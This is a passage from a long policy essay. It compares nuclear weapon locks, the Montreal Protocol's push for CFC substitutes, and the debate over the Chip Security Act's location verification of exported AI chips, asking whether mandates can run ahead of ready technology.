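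Other objections were organisational. Bellovin writes that officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them. Commanders could also reasonably fear that a device built on distrust would weaken the loyalty behind their existing safeguards, which were selection, discipline and rules that no one should be alone with a weapon. The Soviet Union declined an American offer of lock technology in 1971, preferring, in Bellovin's account, "people watching people who watched still other people". Its system divided control between the military, the KGB and a political officer.

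Human supervision works less well at the top of an organisation, where fewer people can object. Bellovin quotes a general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles. The general used to worry that Power "was not stable", and Power could have launched these weapons under certain conditions.

Lemnitzer also doubted that weapons solely in American custody needed locks. His argument applied to foreign seizure but not to the danger from American personnel, which Wiesner also wanted the locks to guard against. Holifield's congressional committee had helped to start the programme, but it agreed with Lemnitzer about weapons on American ships. It wanted experience with the locks before the government put them on everything.

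According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks in Europe because they could place locked weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. But some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, and half of the locks in service in 1981 were mechanical combination locks.

### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman, the long-range missile that SAC kept in underground silos in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon postponed a decision on locks for the missile until a feasibility report was ready, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, told Blair four decades later that he had personally made sure the locks were installed.

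Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but set them all to 00000000, and that the launch checklist required crews to check that they were still set to zeros. When McNamara heard this, he said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". If both men were right, McNamara had the will and the authority as defence secretary to require a safeguard, and Strategic Air Command disabled it without his knowledge.

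The Air Force told the House Armed Services Committee that an eight-zero code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The Air Force also said that even after a crew had enabled a missile, the launch command had to come from two separate control centres, using codes that neither centre stored, according to Commonplace Facts (2020).

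Blair (2015) answered with official documents. Under the Minuteman manual in force in June 1973, crews were to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist in the same manual had no step for entering a secret code in wartime, so crews only turned the enabling switch. The March 1978 manual added an instruction to enter an unlock code first.

SAC's official history for 1977 is stronger evidence, because SAC wrote it long before the dispute. It says that SAC had to end each control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. New panels would then work only with a code that arrived in the launch order, so the code must previously have been in the centre. The quoted passage does not give the code, so the claim about the zeros rests on the older manual and Blair's memory. The more important claim, that crews needed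 no unlocking code from outside, is well supported. The denial may be narrowly true, for instance if the Air Force regarded the zeros as a resting position rather than a code. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist who reviewed Blair's material, told reporters that Blair was right about the larger history of SAC's resistance to technical safeguards.

Kennedy's 1962 order applied only to weapons for NATO, so it would be too strong to say that Strategic Air Command (SAC) disobeyed it. SAC also required two people to be present, and a launch needed a second control centre, so one officer could not easily have launched a missile alone.

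SAC adopted real codes in 1977 because it wanted to save money. It planned to employ fewer missile crews, each on duty more often, and to let one officer sleep during a shift. That weakened the rule requiring two people to watch each other, and the new panels made up for it. Blair had been pressing the Air Force to activate the locks since he left in 1974, and he published an article on terrorist threats to nuclear weapons in 1977, but the passages he quotes from the official history mention only the sleeping crews. Communications may also have improved since 1962, which would have reduced the danger of lockout. Still, SAC accepted a code from outside once the lock helped it carry out its own plan, which suggests that its earlier resistance was at least partly organisational.

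### Submarines and the British bombs

Submarines present the hardest technical problem because most radio signals cannot reach them underwater. Bellovin notes that the extremely low-frequency signals that reach deep submarines carry about one bit a minute. A 12-digit code contains about 40 bits, so sending it would take about 40 minutes, even without allowing for errors. Submarines could receive faster signals nearer the surface, but they would be easier to detect there.

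The United States exempted its submarine missiles from locks until 1991, when a commission under President George H. W. Bush decided that they should have them too. The Navy had fitted the locks by 1997, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), summarising a BBC investigation. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and a surprise attack on Washington had become much less likely, so a delay in sending the code mattered less.

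AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) records that British submarine commanders could still, in theory, launch nuclear missiles without a code from the prime minister, although the defence ministry defended its safeguards. In Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), the physicist James Acton explains that if an attack destroyed the British government, nobody might be left to send an order, so the submarines had to be able to retaliate without one. A lock that needed a code from London could make the missiles useless in the situation for which Britain built them. Each new prime minister instead writes sealed instructions, which the commander opens only after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. One of the last tests is whether the BBC's morning radio news has been silent for several days.

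That reasoning applies less well to the Royal Air Force's bombs, which were on guarded bases rather than under the sea. According to the World Socialist Web Site's account of the BBC investigation, until 1998 crews armed them by turning a bicycle-lock key, and the bombs themselves had no other security. The RAF Museum's *WE177C Nuclear practice bomb, inert* describes armed guards and zones where nobody could be alone with a bomb. These measures could stop an intruder or one disturbed airman, but not a group of officers acting together.

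In the 1960s Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, suggested to the defence secretary, Denis Healey, that British weapons needed permissive action links. The Royal Navy fiercely resisted an attempt to introduce a similar system in 1966, and the government let the matter drop. The air force's bombs went without locks for another three decades. Technical difficulty does not explain this, since Kennedy's order had already covered American bombs for allied aircraft, including British aircraft. A more likely explanation is that the American locks had begun as a way to keep control of weapons on allied soil, and Britain's own bombs raised no question of foreign custody.

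## The ozone treaty and the search for substitutes

American laboratories had built a working nuclear lock, and a few railways were running automatic brakes, before the government required either. Governments agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that once cooled refrigerators and propelled hair spray, before chemical companies had finished replacements for the most important uses. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, committed them to halving CFCs by 1998. Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have since fallen by more than 95 percent.

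### Why the problem was a chemical one

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin scattering of it high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

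Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with ozone again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Because some CFCs last more than a century, the damage continues long after emissions stop.

Industry valued CFCs because they were stable and cheap, and did not burn, poison people or corrode metal. A good substitute had to keep these properties and put less chlorine into the stratosphere. As Dugoua (2023) explains in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, chemists knew which kinds of molecules to try. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Patents on such molecules go back to the 1930s. But companies did not know how to make most of them cheaply in bulk, whether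 they were toxic, or how to redesign millions of cooling systems around them.

### From spray cans to the ozone hole

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs were carrying chlorine to the ozone layer. American consumers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned them in all but essential sprays. The ban was easy to obey because a pump or another propellant could replace CFCs in sprays, but it did nothing about uses where CFCs were harder to replace. Dugoua finds very few patents or scientific articles on the main CFC substitutes in the years after the ban.

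Industry argued that substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents were unavailable or too expensive. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, said that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. In 1979 the Rand Corporation estimated that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 percent at any price, while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50 percent. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, argues in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that people who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut industry's claims.

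The EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, and producers and users formed an alliance to resist them. The scientific case then weakened for a time, as the academy lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the new Reagan administration was hostile to regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive" (quoted in *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 study of DuPont's strategy).

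Heckert's reasoning can be written as an inequality. If a substitute will sell only once governments restrict CFCs, a company will invest in it when

p × V > R

where R is the cost of the research and factories, V is the profit if restrictions come, and p is the company's estimate of the chance that they will. Suppose, with invented figures, that R is $300 million and V is $1 billion. The investment makes sense only if the chance of restrictions is above 30 percent, and in 1981 it looked close to zero. Industry could therefore say truthfully that it had no substitutes ready, but part of the reason was that nobody expected a law.

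In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s, a drop no model had predicted. American and Japanese satellites had passed over the same region, but engineers had programmed the computers to reject such low readings as errors. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in Senate testimony that most scientists at first considered the "ozone hole" an anomaly that might have natural causes (Benedick (2005), *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Firm evidence that CFCs were responsible came only after the treaty was signed.

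The ozone hole was still a focusing event, although it may have moved officials and companies more than the public. The political scientist Roger Pielke notes in Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* that ozone depletion ranked only fourteenth among 28 environmental problems in an American poll taken the winter after the signing.

### DuPont's reversal

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Almost every scenario showed significant ozone loss. Steed also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. That September, DuPont publicly supported an international limit on production.

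Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was also pursuing a profit. The two main CFCs had earned little since the American aerosol market collapsed and left producers with too many factories. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. Customers could afford the increase because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. In a hypothetical $600 refrigerator containing $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3 percent.

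DuPont abandoned CFC substitutes around 1981 because they were too expensive. Five years later, it expected governments to limit the cheaper CFCs, so the high price of substitutes became a reason to support regulation. DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to a national law, because a treaty would bind its European rivals too. American producers had lost about a fifth of the world market because of their country's aerosol ban, while the Europeans kept selling.

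DuPont changed its position more gradually than its later reputation suggests. In 1986 it wanted a cap on CFCs but still said that the science did not justify immediate cuts. It accepted the treaty's 50 percent cut partly because Congress or the EPA might have imposed something stricter. It did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, within a week of an international scientific panel's report that ozone was also being lost over the northern hemisphere. Company officials said that science alone drove this decision, but the findings also made tighter regulation more likely, so the timing fits either explanation. Even then, DuPont said that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

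### The treaty's working parts

The United States went into the negotiations asking for a 95 percent cut, and the European Community wanted a freeze. Three producers, Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst, had considerable influence on the European position. Benedick says his delegation found an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Some in Washington also resisted, especially the White House budget office, although the Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action. The two sides compromised on a 50 percent cut. In London in 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they tightened the rules again.

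Expert panels did much to make these later steps possible. The treaty required its members to review the controls periodically, and a technology panel began work in late 1988 to advise them. Its organisers set up a separate group for each kind of use, such as refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. Most of the experts came from companies that used CFCs. Until 1990, the organisers kept out experts from the companies that made CFCs, because negotiators did not trust them. Each group worked through particular products and processes and reported how far and how soon industry could replace the chemicals in each.

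Parson argues that the panel succeeded because the treaty had changed what companies wanted from it. In 1979, an expert who found a cheap way to cut CFCs would have invited regulation of his employer. After 1987, the employer had to cut them anyway, and the panel offered free help from the best engineers in the industry, with protection from antitrust law. The organisers also mixed people whose interests conflicted. Companies selling alternatives wanted a fast transition, while those that would pay for it wanted a slower one, and rival suppliers quickly attacked each other's exaggerations. The panel often reported that cuts could go faster than people had believed, and it usually proved right or slightly too cautious. But where companies thought they could still block new controls, they sent weaker experts and the reports suffered.

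The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries that had not joined. It threatened to extend these restrictions to goods made using CFCs, such as electronics. Without them, a producer could have moved its factory to a non-member country and sold from there. The restrictions also gave countries a reason to join, because those that stayed out would lose customers. According to Dugoua's summary of his work, the economist Scott Barrett regards these measures as the solution to the treaty's enforcement problem.

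When the members moved to a full phase-out, they allowed exemptions for essential uses. A use qualified if it was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example. The exemptions let governments set a date for ending all other uses without waiting for substitutes in the hardest cases, but they also gave industry something to lobby for. After the members added the pesticide methyl bromide to the controlled list, American farmers and producers fought the ban and the United States pressed for exemptions.

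Poorer countries presented a different difficulty. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem", and India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90 percent of CFCs. The treaty allowed developing countries to increase their use up to a set level for ten years before making cuts. In 1990 the richer members also agreed to a fund to help pay for the change, and Sunstein puts its initial resources at $400 million. But the richer members refused to make their companies license the new technology, and this refusal protected DuPont and the other large producers.

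### Did the treaty produce the substitutes?

Pielke argues that the technology came before the treaty. DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading alternative to CFCs, as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. In Pielke's account, the treaty succeeded because a substitute was already within reach. Parson calls this simply wrong. In comments relayed by the blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011), he says the advances that showed alternatives were viable all came after the decision to cut CFCs by half.

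Dugoua counted the yearly mentions of 14 leading candidates for CFC substitutes in American patents and scientific articles. For comparison, she used a group of hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. Both counts for the substitutes were low and flat until 1987. Relative to the comparison group, patents then rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals, gives smaller increases of about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles.

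Patents climbed gradually after the treaty was signed, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have patented them immediately after the signing.

Her method cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other news about ozone. The scientific panel's report and DuPont's promise to leave the market both came within seven months of the signing, and neither would have affected research on the comparison chemicals. Patents also measure effort better than success. Still, the flat line before 1987 is hard to reconcile with the claim that substitutes were ready. It fits better with Pielke's actual evidence, which is that DuPont had a promising molecule in 1980 and then stopped working on it.

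Some of the best solutions required no substitute chemical. Electronics companies had used CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, to clean circuit boards. Many switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, and AT&T helped develop a solvent from citrus fruit. One manager said that "the writing was on the wall" and that his firm preferred to move at its own pace. The companies that bought CFCs knew things about their factories that the producers did not, but they had little reason to use that knowledge while CFCs were cheap and legal.

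The ozone treaty shows how regulation can change technical feasibility. The Rand and academy studies may have fairly described what industry could do in 1979, when hardly anyone was trying to replace CFCs outside spray cans, but they wrongly treated that as a permanent limit. Dugoua compares the task to a cost curve that starts low and flat, because companies could make the first cuts by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully, and then becomes steep and uncertain. The 1987 target mostly required the cheap cuts. The work companies did to meet it lowered the cost of the next ones, and governments could then agree to more.

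The new chemicals, HFCs, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty's members later had to limit them too, through the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

### What the United States expected to gain

Sunstein compares American estimates for Montreal with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that required rich countries to cut greenhouse gases by about 5 percent from 1990 levels. The Montreal figures come from the EPA and the Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

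| Effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the difference is too small to matter here. Most of Montreal's estimated benefit came from preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. A forecast that long is very uncertain, and the EPA used a low discount rate, which made distant benefits look larger. But the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if the agency had overstated them a hundredfold. For the rule on automatic train braking, by contrast, the costs exceeded the benefits by about 20 to 1.

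The Kyoto estimate is much more open to dispute. Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, largely because it set no limits for China, India and other developing countries. Other economists expected far more damage from climate change, and a first agreement might have led to stronger ones. Sunstein uses the numbers to show roughly what American officials believed when they made their decisions, without endorsing them.

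There is direct evidence that such beliefs mattered for the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 the budget office and the EPA disagreed over how strict the controls should be, and a participant recalled that a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers was "a major break". The study found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on industry's figures.

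### Interest, diplomacy or expertise

Sunstein concludes that national self-interest explains the treaty. Barrett's theory similarly predicts that countries sign such agreements only when the costs to them are low and the benefits high. Self-interest explains American support well but its timing less well, because Americans were already at risk of skin cancer in 1981, when their government did almost nothing about refrigerants and solvents. It also does not easily explain why Britain resisted controls until ICI saw a market in substitutes. Sunstein attributes Britain's early position largely to ICI's influence and the value of its exports, which suggests that a government's view of the national interest can depend on which company it listens to.

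Benedick gives more credit to scientists and negotiators. He says that the agreement was only narrowly reached, that its targets were at first beyond the best available technology, and that it signalled to the market that research would now be profitable. As a negotiator he had reason to emphasise negotiation, but Dugoua's data support him on the market signal. Parson's account mainly concerns the years after 1987, so it is compatible with either of the other two. Self-interest can explain why the United States wanted a treaty, diplomacy can explain why the Europeans accepted more than a freeze, and the panels can explain how a 50 percent cut became a ban.

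The real disagreement is over whether governments in 1987 committed themselves to anything difficult. Dugoua argues that they expected the commitment to be cheap, provided that companies did the research. That supports a limited version of the claim that political will comes first. Governments did not have to wait for a finished technology, and waiting would probably have delayed it. But chemists already had a short list of molecules, industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, and the largest producer expected to profit from selling them. The railways had no such product to sell when Congress ordered them to install automatic braking, and their costs rose instead of falling. A mandate can give companies a reason to finish a technology whose principles they understand, but it is much less certain to produce one when nobody yet knows what kind of solution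 would work.

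## Checking where AI chips are

Engineers know how to locate a distant computer by timing its replies, but turning that method into a check on AI chips has taken longer. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI models. Most of them come from the American company Nvidia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the restrictions, has no routine way to find out where a chip goes after export. In May 2025 members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act to create one. By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, but with much looser requirements.

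### Measuring distance with a clock

GPS does not suit this task. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, and people can fake them. Most proposals time a message instead:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
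3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
4. From the time the round trip took, the server works out how far away the chip could be.

The random number has to be new each time. Otherwise, as *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) points out, the owner could store the first answer, move the chip and send the same answer again.

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

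d = 200 × t / 2

because the signal has to travel both ways. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. The reply would take 3 milliseconds over a perfect connection. If the network and the chip's own processing add another 7 milliseconds, the delay shows only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That still rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

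Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that every reply passes through the host computer's operating system, its network card and the internet, so the server must allow generous time limits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, puts the figure at about 50 miles. Accuracy to within 20 miles would require keeping unexplained delay below about a third of a millisecond.

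Either figure is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. The check is also weaker near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a single server there could rule out China only if the reply came back within about 1.3 milliseconds. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be, if the servers' recorded positions are correct. In a test described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), one of 169 measurement stations returned a physically impossible time because its operator had registered the wrong location.

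Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer, so a smuggler cannot fake a permitted location by slowing the replies. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could use unusually fast private lines to fool a server that assumes ordinary internet speeds, or could take over a landmark server. Someone who copied a chip's key could also have another computer answer in the chip's place.

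A chip with no internet connection cannot respond to a location check. Smugglers would presumably keep stolen chips offline, so BIS would seldom detect a chip in Shenzhen and would more often find that one had stopped responding. Some lawful owners also keep their machines offline for security, so a missing response is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling.

### Smugglers, inspectors and dummy servers

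Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald says that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of GPUs or 10,000. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Vietnam Star, a less established outlet, reports American investigations into rings alleged to have smuggled more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

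BIS can send inspectors, but inspections are slow and smugglers can stage what inspectors see. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A replica has no working chip, so it could not have signed a landmark server's challenge.

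Avellar and Grunewald rate most of the alternatives for effectiveness:

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the data centre | High | Expensive, and open to staging |
| Timed replies from the chip | High | Works only once the chip is installed and online |
| Demand to return a random chip within 24–48 hours | High | Needs a register of chips, and staff to receive them |
| Live video tour | Medium | Open to staging or AI-generated video |
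| Check of shipping documents | Low | Open to forgery |
| Company's statement that it still has its chips | Not rated | Depends on the company's honesty and control |

The "high" rating for timed replies is a judgement about a method that nobody has yet used to enforce export controls, and which Avellar and Grunewald call novel. They recommend using it as a first check, followed by video or a visit if something looks wrong. That would suit BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect it to remain short of resources even if Congress agrees.

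Timed replies are also cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the cost estimates that most supporters use: under $1 million for the firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers. Even if the network served only 100,000 GPUs, it would cost $25 to $125 per GPU each year, and a data-centre GPU sells for tens of thousands of dollars. This direct cost is too small to explain the opposition. The benefit is much harder to estimate, because the value of the smuggled chips is not the same as the harm that Chinese access to them might do.

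### What the bill required and what industry feared

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, and its House sponsors included the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster. The House sponsors said the technology to carry it out already existed. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on exported chips within 180 days of enactment, using "feasible and appropriate" techniques. In July, the White House's AI plan called on the government to explore location verification features.

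That month the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, and other trade bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before acting. Some critics said that 180 days was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the key the method needs. By one IAPS estimate, the whole system could be ready in six months.

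The sponsors made some concessions. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from July, replaced the 180 days with one year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, which left more room for measures outside the chip. Huizenga filed a similar amendment with the House Rules Committee (2025) at the end of August, apparently for that year's defence bill.

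Nvidia's public argument was mainly about security. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. This is a good argument against a remote off switch, but the bill did not require one, and a signed reply to a timing message gives nobody control of the chip. There is still a smaller security risk, since any new software that answers outside messages gives hackers something else to attack.

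The loss of privacy is also a matter of degree. A timed reply reveals a chip's rough location but none of the data on it, while a government register of every chip and its user would reveal a good deal about a customer's business.

Lost sales are a more serious concern. Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips while the bill was under discussion, and foreign buyers may distrust American tracking even if the engineering is harmless. If enough of them turned to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, the United States would lose the sales and the ability to see where the chips were. Transformer notes that Huawei remained far behind in quality and scale, which made this danger less immediate.

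Honest customers would also bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, who sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, said additional safeguards were good for weeding out "the bad players" but feared that new export rules would slow buyers who had already passed background checks (quoted by Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Some supporters have a financial interest too. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* presents timed replies as an application of existing technology. GeoComply sells location checks, and its web page *Location verification for export controls* both markets them for this purpose and discusses the bill. GeoComply's experience is relevant, but its claim that the technology is ready deserves as much caution as a chip maker's claim that it is not.

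In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The same month, the SIA opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

### Nvidia's private answer and public troubles

By then Nvidia had its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses data from servers and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. It was optional at first. *5G CATS* points out that the data centre's operator installs such software and can therefore disable or remove it.

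In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the bill's measures were technically possible. Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

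This is one lawmaker's recollection of unwritten remarks, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill. The remarks might also have been about roughly checking which country a chip is in, while the SIA meant a system that could withstand determined smugglers, in which case both statements could be true. But Foster's account fits what Nvidia was already selling, and it makes a blanket claim of infeasibility harder to believe.

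*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes a federal investigation into rerouted chips, new restrictions on seven Asian firms, and documents showing that the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. Members of both parties called for tighter limits.

On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a starting date, a list of chip models or the total number of chips it has sold, so nobody can work out what share the tool covers. The signed replies reportedly work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs.

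Three days later, Huang acknowledged in testimony before the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

### The defence bill

The bill's supporters chose to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy and authorises spending levels. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in it because he wants the military spending. A smaller bill attached this way doesn't need its own time on the Senate floor, but a few negotiators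 can drop it.

Supporters of chip controls had already lost this way in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to strip the Gain AI Act, a related measure on chip exports, from the defence bill. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his legislation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had since expressed support for it.

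In July 2026 Banks got another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill that month while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The Chip Security Act was still one of three chip bills waiting for inclusion in November.

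On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three chip bills to the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.

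As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, and both houses still had to pass it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, had estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

The phrase "or inventory monitoring" matters a great deal. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version offered for the House defence bill in June, lists timed replies as only one acceptable mechanism. Regular audits would also count, as would statements from a trusted company that keeps continuous control of its chips. The main provisions were:

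- The Commerce Department would study the options, report to Congress within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year.
- The rule could vary by region and by company, and would cover only data-centre chips outside the United States.
- The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user.
- Nothing in the section would direct the department to require a kill switch or changes to a chip's hardware.
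- The department could waive the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness and met certain other conditions.

This version answers many of the industry's objections. It includes the feasibility study that the trade bodies had requested, and companies could comply without a new tracking system. Unlike a technology-forcing rule, it requires only techniques that are already feasible when the law takes effect. Because of this flexibility, the act could become law without requiring any chip to respond to a landmark server.

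### Which obstacle mattered, and when

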